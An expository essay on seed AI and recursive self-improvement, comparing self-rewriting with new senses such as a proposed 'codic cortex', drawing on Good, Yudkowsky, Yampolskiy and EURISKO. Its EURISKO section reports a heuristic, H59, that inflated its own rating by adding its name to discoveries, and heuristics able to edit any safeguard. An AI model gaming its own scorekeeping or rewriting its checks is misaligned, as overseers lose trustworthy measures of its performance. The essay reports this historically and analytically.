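# How a self-improving AI would gain ability: rewriting itself or acquiring new senses

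## What a seed AI is and what "new senses" can mean

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that becomes more capable by working on its own design. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined it as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The paper, which appeared in print in 2007, also lists advantages that an artificial mind might have over a human one. The first is "new sensory modalities", which would let a system perceive something its makers cannot. The last is "recursive self-enhancement", in which a system would get better at improving itself, so its gains could build on one another.

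Definitions of seed AI differ in how much they require. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, Yudkowsky's announcement of an earlier paper, required only that the system understand and rewrite its own source code. The entry on the forum LessWrong adds that it does so without human intervention, and describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and improves over many iterations to human level and beyond. This goes further than the 2002 paper, in which Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement is useful only once a system has some intelligence to apply, so the seed is already a working mind, if a weak one. He expected human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages, while the AI improved small parts of itself against clear measures of success.

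The argument behind seed AI is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

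The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why the step repeats. If humans can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, then that machine can build one more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. The argument requires two assumptions: that we can compare intelligence across systems, and that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The second assumption could be false, because a machine much more intelligent than its makers might still find each improvement harder to make than the last.

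In Good's argument, the whole gain in ability comes from skill at design. The argument does not require a program that edits itself, and it does not depend on what the machine can perceive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the argument as describing a feedback process in technology, which could run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together.

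### Improving the improver

Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, to its weights (the numbers a neural network learns during training) or to the software around it, whether or not the change helps. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code to evade detection software but get no better at anything else. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses such viruses to distinguish self-modification from self-improvement.

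Improvement can also stop. Yampolskiy imagines taking a program that speeds up other programs and running it on its own source code. The first pass might yield a gain of 20%, the second 3%, and after a few more there would be no gains left. Recursive self-improvement requires that the system "gets better at getting better", and this program does not.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the difference into a formula. With its version numbers dropped, it reads:

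X′ = I(X, Φ)

X is whatever changes, such as a draft answer, a model's weights, or the tools and memory around the model. X′ is the same thing after the change. Φ (phi) is the feedback that guides the change. I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and selects which to apply. The loop becomes recursive when the improver itself improves. If I stayed the same, producing better agents over a thousand rounds would not alone show recursion. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) frames the same idea as a test of whether a change that the system retains alters how it produces the next improvement.

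Whether any system qualifies depends on how strictly one reads the term. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) finds no deployed system that has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects wordings from Good onwards. It includes a June 2026 statement in which the AI company Anthropic says "We are not there yet" about a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Jack Clark, who co-wrote that statement, has also described a "prosaic" version in which the productivity of the AI labs themselves begins to compound. This is a much weaker standard, and people who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun are often using different definitions.

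In the formula, the senses are part of Φ. Some feedback comes from the system itself, as when a model grades its own answers. If all the data and judgements come from inside the system, the process is a closed loop. An external signal is information or correction that the system does not generate, such as a thermometer reading, a proof checker's result or the rules of a game.

Yampolskiy excludes better sensors from the definition of recursive self-improvement. Higher sensor resolution, like extra memory or a faster processor, raises performance without making the system better at improving itself. But a system could also invent a better way to interpret images from the camera it already has, and people call that a new sense too.

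### Channels and modalities

A sensory channel, such as an infrared camera, is a source of measurements that gives a system information it did not have. A sensory modality is the processing that turns a kind of raw data into perceived features, as the visual cortex does with signals from the eye. A system can gain a new modality without gaining a new sensor.

Human colour vision shows what a missing channel costs. Natural surfaces differ in how they reflect light along roughly five to seven dimensions, according to research that Yudkowsky cites, and the human eye has three kinds of cone to measure them with. So there are surfaces that look exactly the same colour and are physically different. Staring harder does nothing. (Carrying both to a window might, since different light gives the eye a fresh measurement.)

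The rest of seeing happens after the measurement. When a chess pawn is tipped slightly to one side, the signals from the retina change, but a person still sees the same pawn at a new angle. Yudkowsky treats this kind of recognition as the characteristic work of a modality. The forum post *Sensory modality for code* analyzes a simpler case, a program that watches a robot soccer match through one overhead camera. To turn the camera's signals into a sense, the program has to pick out unusual pixels, find shapes of a single colour, and assemble those shapes into robots and a ball using stored information about how the tops of the robots look. Then it converts positions in the picture into positions on the field and compares them with earlier positions to keep track of which robot is which. Many of these steps discard information, such as the robots' texture, and none adds a measurement. The result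 is useful because the rest of the program can reason with it.

Writers on seed AI mostly used "new senses" to mean modalities, and mostly a modality for program code. Yudkowsky's entry on new senses in the 2002 list discusses only that one. Elsewhere the paper suggests three starter senses for a primitive AI, for simulated billiard balls, a large Go board and code. In each case the AI would receive accurate data directly from the structures that make up its virtual world, so a better sensor would add almost nothing. The difficulty would lie in the layers of feature detectors above the data. Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, had already described the sense for code as an exact analogue of the visual cortex, which sees code but does not write it.

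Yampolskiy describes the same advantage as "native sensory hardware for source code", which makes it sound more like an input channel than it is. A human programmer can already read every character of the code. Yudkowsky compared human programmers to a blind painter with no visual cortex, which places the handicap in how they process code.

Code also suits a sense of this kind unusually well, because a program's complete listing, its inputs and the rules of the machine that runs it normally determine what the program will do. A photograph, by contrast, leaves out many facts about its subject. Working out what a program will do may still take a great deal of computation, and no general method can answer every question about every program.

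### The hot pan

Suppose a robot with an ordinary camera has to tell hot pans from cold ones. Half the pans it meets are hot, and hot and cold pans look identical in visible light. Every picture is then as likely to come from a hot pan as from a cold one, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, looking at the picture doesn't change the odds. The robot will be right half the time. A bigger network, more time to reason or a rewritten vision program wouldn't improve this, because the picture contains no information about whether the pan is hot. An infrared sensor would solve the problem by providing that information.

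Now suppose that faint steam rises from eight in ten hot pans and never from a cold one. A robot whose vision software discards the steam as noise still scores 50%. A robot that detects it can call a pan hot when there is steam and cold when there is none. It will be right about 80% of the hot pans and all of the cold ones, or 90% overall. Both robots have the same camera and the same pictures, so the 40-point gain comes entirely from better processing. Only a new measurement can add the last ten points, because a hot pan without steam looks just like a cold one.

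Engineers run into the first version of this problem in practice. *Text2Thermal* (2026), on generating thermal images, points out that two vehicles can look identical in an ordinary photograph but entirely different in a thermal one if somebody has just driven one of them. Many thermal images are consistent with a single visible image, so a program that converts visible images into thermal ones has to guess. *Text2Thermal* supplies the missing facts in words, including which objects are giving off heat. A channel can therefore be a verbal description as well as a sensor, such as someone telling the robot that the stove has been on.

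*Safe-Night VLA* (2026) describes a case close to the pan example. It uses a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs movements. The robot must pick up either a bottle of hot water (about 60°C) or a physically identical bottle of cold water (about 20°C). The bottles look the same to an ordinary camera, but the hot one appears bright to a thermal camera. The system turns the thermal reading into a false-colour picture and feeds it to a vision network whose weights stay frozen, so the new information does not depend on any improvement in that network. The scene also includes a second heated object that did not appear in training. A robot that simply moved towards the warmest thing could go to the wrong place, so it has to recognise the bottle as well as the heat.

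*Thermo-VLA* (2026) shows the same need for processing. It gives a humanoid robot a thermal channel, then adds components that break the readings into features and combine them with the ordinary image. In some tasks the robot must rank objects by temperature, which takes more than a raw reading. To measure how much the thermal channel itself contributes, *HEARTH* (2026) compares a model trained with thermal images against one trained on ordinary images alone, under matched conditions.

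In this example, self-improvement would change the robot's processing. A robot that can rewrite its own vision software might discover the haze detector without help and improve from 50% to 90%. If it also became better at discovering detectors, it would solve the next kitchen problem faster, which would be recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. If the pictures were identical, no amount of rewriting would raise it above 50%.

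Even in the steamy kitchen, the robot can't tell whether the new detector is better than the old one unless it knows which pans really were hot. That takes a thermometer, a burnt gripper or a person who tells it. In a closed loop, it could check only whether the detector agreed with the robot's earlier guesses, which were no better than chance.

The two sources of ability can support each other. Skill at design can give an AI new sources of information. A capable enough robot would flick water at the pan and watch whether it sizzled, which gets a new measurement out of the old camera, or it would order an infrared sensor. A new sense can also help start self-improvement, which was its main purpose in the original proposal. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with a sense for code might beat humans at programming before it matched them in general intelligence, which would let it start useful work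 on itself sooner.

That prediction was about systems nobody had built, but we can now compare it with existing AI systems. Did the proposers expect a seed AI to surpass humans mainly because it could perceive what they cannot, or because it could rewrite itself? Which of these abilities has made machines more capable?

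## To 2000: self-rewriting programs and a proposed sense for code

A program called EURISKO had already changed its own methods by the time Yudkowsky published his first long account of seed AI in 1998. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 and spent the next six years getting it to work. EURISKO searched for new ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying, and it could apply those rules to one another as well as to the subject it was exploring.

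### EURISKO

Lenat developed EURISKO to overcome the limits of his earlier program, AM, which had rediscovered parts of elementary mathematics by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. For example, AM could take a test for "set of sets", replace "set" with "list", and look for things that passed the new test. This worked well until the definitions grew long and AM needed new heuristics, which it had no way of finding. Lenat (1983) recalls in *EURISKO* that letting the heuristics operate on one another, the obvious remedy, gave terrible results time after time.

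The trouble was the heuristics' format. Each consisted of two blocks of Lisp, one for when to act and one for what to do, and some blocks ran to more than a page. A blind change to a page of code nearly always breaks it. Lenat's group gradually split the blocks into small labelled slots, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Each slot held one familiar kind of thing, so a simple change now tended to produce another heuristic that made sense.

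Lenat describes a heuristic called H12 that had a long record of success. EURISKO had another heuristic for generalising anything with such a record, so it loosened H12's entry condition by replacing an AND with an OR. The new version passed its first relevance check much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before, and EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO then wrote several rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake, and tracked how well they performed. One of the rules that survived forbade replacing AND with OR in the condition of any heuristic.

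That rule governed later changes, so it counts as a small improvement in how the program improves itself. Lenat's best evidence that such rules helped comes from a simulation of biological evolution, where EURISKO learned which mutations go well together, so an animal might gain thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. The simulated animals progressed quickly under the learned rules but hardly at all under random mutation. Lenat gives no figures for the comparison, and he doesn't show that the program found new rules any faster as it accumulated them.

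EURISKO became famous for winning at a wargame, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, from armour to meson guns, and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between the variants, and derived design rules from the differences between winners and losers. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships.

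Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so a ship with 82 people aboard was left with 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, and the ship fought on as before. Lenat was happy with this, since his goal was to win a tournament.

Lenat also guided the program heavily. Each morning he went through the night's results, threw out heuristics that looked wrong to him and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. The rest of the guidance came from the simulated battles, which ran on rules that people had written and typed in. EURISKO therefore depended on people, and Lenat recognized that this limited what it could learn. A program that learns from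 a simulator of Newtonian mechanics, he wrote, might arrive at Newton's laws but not Einstein's. The robot facing identical-looking pans was stuck for the same reason.

EURISKO could also edit parts of its own program. Lisp has a fast, strict test of whether two things are equal and a slower, looser one. EURISKO found that the strict test was a special case of the looser one and began swapping them in its own code. Most swaps were useless or introduced bugs, but a few were improvements. Its attempts to change the code that controlled its overall operation always introduced bugs.

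One new heuristic, H59, rose almost to the top of the scale EURISKO used to rate its own rules. Lenat's group watched with some excitement, then found that H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. A system that can edit its own scorekeeping can raise its score without getting any better. Because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard the group might add, the group eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

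EURISKO's successes at programming all involved functions that Lenat's group had already broken into slots, so that each piece had a known format, purpose and running time. In a large, unlabelled block of Lisp, almost any change was an error. Lenat concluded that a suitable representation mattered even more than discovering new heuristics. EURISKO could improve code only where the parts were labelled, and Yudkowsky later made a similar argument for a sense for code.

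Researchers disputed almost from the start how much all this proved. Lenat himself wrote that in hindsight AM's success looked "much more like a fluke", because short pieces of Lisp happen to match common mathematical ideas so well. He and John Seely Brown followed with a cautiously titled reappraisal, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run the follow-up studies that would explain why it succeeded where it did.

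Outsiders could not run those studies on EURISKO either, because Lenat never released the source code. The forum post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* complains that a programmer can't tell from the paper with Brown even what the main loop looks like. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* recounts how enthusiasts found the files in a Stanford archive after Lenat's death in 2023. A programmer called seveno4 has published a version that runs on a modern revival of Lenat's Lisp system, so people can now see what the program does when left alone. The tournament wins will be harder to check, because Lenat weeded the heuristics every morning and, by his own estimate, deserved more than half the credit.

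### From "Coding a Transhuman AI" to a plan for 2010

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) considered EURISKO the best existing AI program of any kind and the closest to a seed AI. It had worked on its own heuristics and produced things in several fields that no human had produced. He wanted to know why it had stopped.

His answer was part of a dispute with the futurist Max More, who accepted that people would build human-level AI but doubted that it would lead straight to something far more intelligent. In September 1998 Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long, half-finished document that began as a reply to More. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) summarised the argument with three quantities. Power is the available computing hardware, and efficiency is how much intelligence the software gets out of that hardware. Intelligence lets the AI rewrite its software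 to be more efficient, so each gain in intelligence makes possible a gain in efficiency, which raises intelligence further.

Whether an AI can keep improving itself this way depends on the size of each gain compared with the last. Suppose the first rewrite adds 10 points of intelligence and each gain makes possible another half as large. The AI gains 10, then 5, then 2.5, and never gets more than 20 points above where it began. If each gain makes possible another at least as large, the AI keeps improving. Yudkowsky used the name "Transcend Point" for the point where this second pattern begins. He guessed that an AI would stall before reaching it, at the stage where it had to understand its own architecture. That understanding would let it design new abilities, whereas without it the AI could "only optimize optimizers". He thought EURISKO fitted this guess because it could not program itself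 to handle a new domain. The LessWrong entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox makes the same point about EURISKO's limits: people had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for every field, which led Lenat to begin Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts.

*Singularity Analysis* describes a human-level AI that would have a sense for code in addition to its human abilities. Yudkowsky called this sense a codic cortex. He compared human programmers to people trying to learn geometry, or to rotate a solid object in the mind, without a visual cortex. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive its own machine code directly and program much better than its makers. The resulting surge in efficiency would feed the loop of self-improvement. Yudkowsky described the page as a series of educated guesses, and it does not establish how large the surge would be.

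A year later, the sense for code had become the first priority. *The Plan to Singularity* describes how to create smarter-than-human intelligence by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky chose these dates because he expected nanotechnology to become capable of destroying humanity and wanted AI to arrive first, though he did not think the dates were the most likely ones. He doubted that one private project could do the work in time, so he proposed open-source software that companies would build an industry around.

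The first product would be an intelligent debugger, a tool that finds faults in programs. He noted that information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that made software cheaper would give companies a reason to adopt the system and pay for its development. The debugger would also be a first step towards a self-improving AI, since both must make sense of source code. The plan already compares the human programmer to a blind painter, in this version one who works pixel by pixel. The debugger would supply some of the perception of code that programmers lack.

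Much of the plan was soon out of date. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that better ideas about seed AI might let a small private team build one without the open-source project or the industry. Neither approach had produced a seed AI by 2010.

### What the sense for code would do

Yudkowsky wanted to build AI from "domdules", or domain modules, each of which would let the system represent, notice, understand and invent things in one field. He described the codic cortex as the domdule for source code, so it would invent programs as well as perceive them. In a message of June 1999, though, he was already using vision as a model. David Marr, a pioneer in the study of vision, had explained sight as a series of stages that extract increasingly high-level features, from the flat image through a "two-and-a-half-dimensional" stage to the solid object.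 "We need 2.5D code", Yudkowsky wrote. He added that an AI would not need an artificial world to perceive, because code was already a richer environment than any that humans had seen.

In May 2000 Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." Within days readers were asking what the codic cortex was supposed to do. Billy Brown (2000) tried to answer for him, describing a growing set of tools that would model software components, generate code for common tasks and evolve new parts by trial and selection. He imagined that an AI with these tools would write incomprehensible machine code thousands of times faster than a person could.

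The next day Yudkowsky posted his fullest account of the idea so far, and it was much narrower. A codic cortex, as an exact counterpart of the visual cortex, would only perceive code. It would pick out low-level features of a program, then build these into middle-level features, and then into high-level ones such as modularity, or how cleanly a program divides into separate parts. None of these features would involve a purpose, just as the eye picks out the edge of a knife as a contrast between light and dark before any thought of cutting.

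Yudkowsky's own example of a feature is a missing check. A pointer is a number that gives the location of something in the computer's memory, and a null pointer leads nowhere. A program that tries to follow one will usually crash. Suppose a function receives a pointer to a customer's record and prints the customer's name without first checking that the pointer leads anywhere. The missing check would stand out to a codic cortex as an edge does in a picture. It is harmless if every part of the program that uses the function creates a record first, because then no null pointer can arrive. Yudkowsky counted that kind of guarantee as a feature too. But one part might look up a number typed by a user and pass on a null pointer when it finds no match. A human reviewer would discover this by tracing the path step by step, while an AI with the sense would see the missing check along with everything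 around it.

Yudkowsky thought yes-or-no features like these were still too rigid to count as true perception. He suggested that the system run each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to build a statistical picture of what the line did. In the customer program, the typical inputs might all belong to real customers, so the line would print a name every time. If 30 of the thousand random numbers belonged to nobody, the program would crash 30 times. The AI would then perceive a line that usually prints a name and occasionally crashes the program, before it knew what the program was for.

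Understanding would come next, in another part of the mind. Yudkowsky's example was a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A person works out what each line should do and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. Beyond a certain program size, the reader loses track and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do rather than what it does, and so can miss bugs. The AI would have all the code and its features in view at once, as far as its working memory allowed. It would use these to form the concept of tic-tac-toe, which it would need before it could imagine new code to fit that concept. In June 2000 Yudkowsky proposed starting much smaller, with an AI that could perceive a single function.

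This explains why Yudkowsky refused to count some impressive programs as senses. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined enormous numbers of positions but extracted features from each board separately. As he understood its design, it had no means of detecting a pattern that recurred across the whole tree of possible moves. It also played chess without any help, whereas a sense is useless on its own. He admitted that this last argument fails as a matter of definition, but stood by it as a practical one. Kasparov had no chess cortex either; he relied on very powerful concepts built on what an ordinary visual cortex provided. A compiler, which translates a program into machine code, would share some parts with a codic cortex, much as computer-aided design software does some of the same things as the visual cortex. But the compiler is not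 connected to anything that forms concepts from what it detects.

A specification this loose needs a test, and Yudkowsky proposed one in the 2002 paper. The Fibonacci sequence runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where each new number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds the thirtieth number by calling itself to find the twenty-eighth and twenty-ninth, and it finds each of those the same way. An iterative program starts from the beginning and repeatedly adds the last two numbers. The two listings can differ in every byte. Yudkowsky asked which features a sense for code would have to extract to perceive them as "the same piece of code", like one object in two orientations.

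The test is hard partly because running both programs on sample inputs can't prove that they agree on every input. The programs also differ greatly in how much computation they need. For the thirtieth number, the plain recursive version calls itself about 2.7 million times, while the iterative version needs about thirty additions. A useful sense would have to register the shared rule and the difference in computation at once, as a person sees both that two drawings show the same chair and that one shows it upside down. Yudkowsky posed this as a design question and had no program that could pass the test.

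### Would it help?

Hal Finney (2000) raised the first objection two days after the May 2000 announcement, asking whether the codic cortex was anything more than an optimising compiler. He argued that small local improvements to code were already routine, and that anything beyond them requires understanding what the code is for. He compared the idea to the creatures in a science-fiction novel that improve a coffee maker by instinct, without ever having tasted coffee. Dan Fabulich, another member of the list, replied that a brain fragment could do part of the work if the rest of the brain gave it something to do. Finney asked again what exactly it would do, and said that the document was not very clear.

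In a post four days later, Yudkowsky accepts Finney's premise. The sense does not detect purposes, which the rest of the mind supplies. This answers the charge of magic but does not establish how much a mind would gain from such a sense.

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, thought the gain would be small. His essay for the Foresight Institute, a think tank concerned with nanotechnology and other future technologies, is undated, but it quotes the blind painter passage from the 2002 paper. He probably wrote it in 2009 or 2010, when his *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as the institute's president. He had already noted in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that attempts to build a system that improves itself indefinitely had failed for half a century.

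In *Singularity and the codic cortex*, Hall granted that much of programming is bookkeeping, which computers do faster than people. But he saw no reason for computers to have the same advantage in the hard part, which is inventing new concepts and understanding what the program is about. He called programming "AI-complete", meaning that a machine able to program would need to be able to do everything else. As evidence, he cited researchers who tried until the early 1980s to turn ordinary specifications into programs automatically. One of his mentors said they failed because the task required understanding the specifications, which nobody could automate without solving the general problem of intelligence. Hall added that people already improve at programming by inventing better languages and algorithms, without any change to their brains.

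If a programmer spends half the time finding out what existing code does and half deciding what new code should do, a perfect sense for code that made the first task instantaneous would double output. If the first task takes nine-tenths of the time, output would rise tenfold. For the design of an AI, Hall in effect puts the share of time spent understanding existing code low and Yudkowsky puts it high, but neither measured it. Yudkowsky would also say that this calculation is incomplete because a mind that never loses track of a large program might attempt designs that a human wouldn't, though this is harder to test.

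EURISKO offers some evidence for both Yudkowsky and Hall. Once Lenat's group had divided the heuristics into slots, simple changes that had nearly always produced useless rules began to produce useful ones. The gain came from making the structure of the code visible, as Yudkowsky would expect. But people needed years of hard thought about what heuristics are to find the right slots, which is Hall's point. Hall's argument is weaker against the more modest claim that an AI could become good at programming before it matches people at everything else. Language models trained on code have since become strong programmers without a separate sense for code.

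A commenter on the LessWrong post *Sensory modality for code* raised a different objection. The discussion is undated, but the site opened in 2009, years after the original proposal. The commenter argued that senses work by discarding detail, which they can do because the physical world repeats itself. One patch of wall is much like the next, and a missing atom changes nothing important. In a program, however, a single wrong bit can cause a crash or a security hole. The commenter concluded that code can't be compressed as images can, and that a "sense" for it could only be another name for careful reasoning.

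As a statement about compression, this is too strong. The same commenter conceded that a web browser's compiled code would probably shrink by half, and called code incompressible only when it was "optimally efficient", which another reader took to mean only that it could not be made shorter. A sense also doesn't need to preserve every bit. The robot soccer program discards the robots' texture because nothing else in the system uses it. Similarly, someone who has recognised that a piece of code finds primes can forget most of the lines and still use it correctly.

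The commenter's better point was that this label fits a broken prime-finder just as well. A program can check whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 4 and so on, stopping once the square of the divisor exceeds the number. If a one-symbol change makes it stop once the square equals or exceeds the number, it will wrongly report that 4, 9, 25 and the squares of all other primes are prime, but it will still be right about nearly everything. Only 168 such squares are below a million, so a thousand random inputs from that range would have about a 15% chance of including at least one. The hundred special inputs might catch the fault if whoever chose them had thought of squares.

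A sense for code would therefore be fallible in the way that sight is. With it, an AI could very quickly see what a program probably does and where to look more closely, but it would still need reasoning or tests to check. The sense might be very useful for ordinary programs, because people write them in a small range of familiar styles. Programmers who set out to deceive can fool human readers too, and there are contests for writing such code.

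Such a sense might work worst in the case it was meant for, an AI rewriting its own code. One commenter was content with a sense that handled only human-style code, and thought an AI that wanted to write in another style would have to work out for itself how to think about it. If a seed AI rewrote itself for speed, its code could gradually lose the regularities its sense had learned to detect. The AI would then have to give up some efficiency to keep its code readable, or redesign the sense as it went along.

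## 2001 to 2009: how the seed AI papers weighed the two sources

By 2001 Yudkowsky had decided that work on an AI's senses would come first and its intelligent redesign of itself much later. That May the Singularity Institute released his *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, a document the length of a short book. In August, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) broke the project into steps.

The programmers would first get each part of the system working in isolation. Then they would make the parts work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, which they had chosen in advance and could trace through the system, fixing whatever failed. The thought had to act on the AI's sensory modalities, so those had to work already. Next the AI would learn to form concepts. The programmers might write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand, then delete it and put the AI in a simulated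 world where the concept would be obviously useful, to see whether the AI formed it again. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe while many of its concepts were still handmade.

Rules that improve other rules, as in EURISKO, would run in the background throughout this first stage. Yudkowsky called that "unintelligent self-modification". In the second stage the AI would understand its own design well enough to rewrite itself in machine code. In the third, people would teach it more than program it, until its skills, especially at design, reached human level.

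Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" to mean a climb that needs no significant further human input and continues until the AI is well past human intelligence. Speed is not part of this definition, although later writers usually include it. Two months earlier, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) had described the design features that would make such an AI benevolent, and he wanted that work finished before any takeoff began. He thought a takeoff would probably start after the AI had a humanlike intelligence but well before it equalled a human. He couldn't rule out an earlier start, because an AI might have advantages over people that made some of his steps unnecessary.

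### Ten advantages of an artificial mind

Yudkowsky listed those advantages the following year in Part III of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He first conceded that humans have about a hundred trillion synapses working in parallel, far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of 2002, and a brain design that has worked for a long time. He then gave ten ways an artificial mind might still do better.

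Yudkowsky's list of ways an AI could gain ability begins with new sensory modalities, and its only example is a sense for code. An AI might also blur the line between deliberate thought and automatic processing, as if Garry Kasparov could write a search program and have its results feed his intuition about a chessboard. It might observe and change mental processes that people can't reach, such as how it forms a memory. It could also absorb new hardware, which Yudkowsky compared with human evolution. The prefrontal part of the human brain grew about sixfold, relative to other primates, over five million years. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

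The fifth advantage, "agglomerativity", is the ability of AIs to share thoughts and skills directly, or to pool their hardware in one large mind. Yudkowsky wrote that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. The sixth advantage is hardware suited to exact calculation and perfect copying. The seventh is speed at simple sequential thinking, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second while chips perform billions of steps. The eighth is that an AI would lack the evolved drives that now work against people's own goals, such as a taste for chocolate over lettuce. The ninth is a catch-all for "everything evolution just didn't think of", and the tenth is recursive self-enhancement.

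The list is not in order of importance, since Yudkowsky calls speed important enough to deserve its own entry but puts it seventh. He gives the new senses three sentences in the list and recursive self-enhancement a whole section after it, which suggests he thought self-improvement mattered more.

The third entry, on introspection, belongs to both sources of ability. An AI watching its own memory at work would be using a kind of perception, and if it altered what it saw, it would be modifying itself. A sense for code would provide part of this perception, because the AI's mind would be made of code.

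Yudkowsky links the first entry to the last through programming. He divides a mind into layers. Computational subsystems, such as the visual cortex, give rise to talents, such as imagining shapes, and talents combine with experience to produce competence in a field, such as carpentry. In people, competence can feed back a little way, since a good carpenter learns new carpentry faster, but he can't use carpentry to improve his visual cortex. In an AI the subsystems are programs, so competence at programming can improve them. A sense for code is a subsystem that would improve this competence, which the AI could then use to improve every subsystem, including the sense itself.

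Yudkowsky also borrowed an image from Peter Voss, another AI developer, who pictured a mind's abilities as a landscape with hills and spikes. A spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the mind's other abilities, while most other spikes do not. Yudkowsky's "infrahuman" AI is substantially worse than a human overall but may excel in a few fields where it has senses that people lack. If one of those fields is programming, the AI can begin useful work on itself while it is still bad at most other things. He then asks how well an AI would program if it had both human-level general intelligence and a sense for code, and leaves the question open.

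His evidence that people lack anything important here is weak. He infers from the fragility of ordinary programs that human programmers lack the right sense. But programs are also fragile because a single wrong symbol can break them, and that would be true even if programmers had the sense. Separating the two explanations would require comparing programmers with and without the sense on the same work, which nobody could do in 2002.

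### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky also argued that redesign should bring gains because there are improvements evolution cannot make. Evolution accumulates small changes one at a time, and each has to be useful when it arises. If two changes help together but harm separately, evolution will almost never produce the pair, though engineers routinely make such coordinated changes. His example is the genetic code, which has 64 three-letter words but specifies only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many words are redundant. Reassigning one of them to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also garble every existing gene that uses the word unless millions of other changes happened at once. Evolution also produced human brains, so they probably contain many well-tuned parts in an arrangement that was never reorganized.

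Yudkowsky thought an AI's ability to reorganize itself would make its progress different in kind from anything in history. He divided any process of improvement into an improver and a content base, the material it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly constant while the content builds on itself. In human culture, for example, knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains doing the learning have hardly changed in tens of thousands of years. Human evolution is another example, with natural selection as the constant improver and genes as the content. In strong self-improvement, gains in the content also make the improver more intelligent.

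Strong self-improvement need not be faster, at least at first. Suppose a team of people improves a piece of software by 10% every year. After ten years, its quality score has risen from 100 to 259. Now suppose an AI works alone on an identical copy. It improves the copy by only 1% in the first year, but its rate of improvement grows by a tenth every year. After ten years its copy has reached just 117, and its yearly rate doesn't pass the team's until the 26th year. If the AI had started at 10%, its copy would have reached 436 in the first ten years. This hypothetical example illustrates why Yudkowsky refused to infer an exponential curve from the history of human culture. Culture grew through an improver that was already powerful, whereas a seed AI would begin with a weak one. An exponential curve might therefore overestimate the AI's early progress and underestimate its later progress.

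This is also why Yudkowsky wanted the seed to be a working mind from the start. He thought such a mind would make recursive self-improvement possible, but he did not expect self-improvement to save anyone the work of building that mind.

Yudkowsky called the start of self-improvement "self-encapsulation." If an AI rewrites the routine that retrieves its memories, it becomes partly the cause of its own memory. When the programmers later make it better at reasoning, it can return to the routine and improve it again, so that one change yields two gains. There may be no third gain, because a slightly better memory may not help the AI see anything else to fix. While the AI has taken over only a few small components, these extra gains are small compared with what the programmers do directly. Each new improvement can spread further as the AI rewrites more of itself.

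He sorted the stages of this development into "epochs", along several separate tracks. The table gives three of them in simplified form.

| Epoch | What the AI understands of its code | Where its improvements run out | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | It can change code without changing the method the code carries out | After one pass through a fixed set of routines | Humans, with the AI as useful as an ordinary compiler |
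| Second | It can change a method to fit simple beliefs about its purpose | More computing finds a few more, always of the same kinds | Humans, apart from a handful of components |
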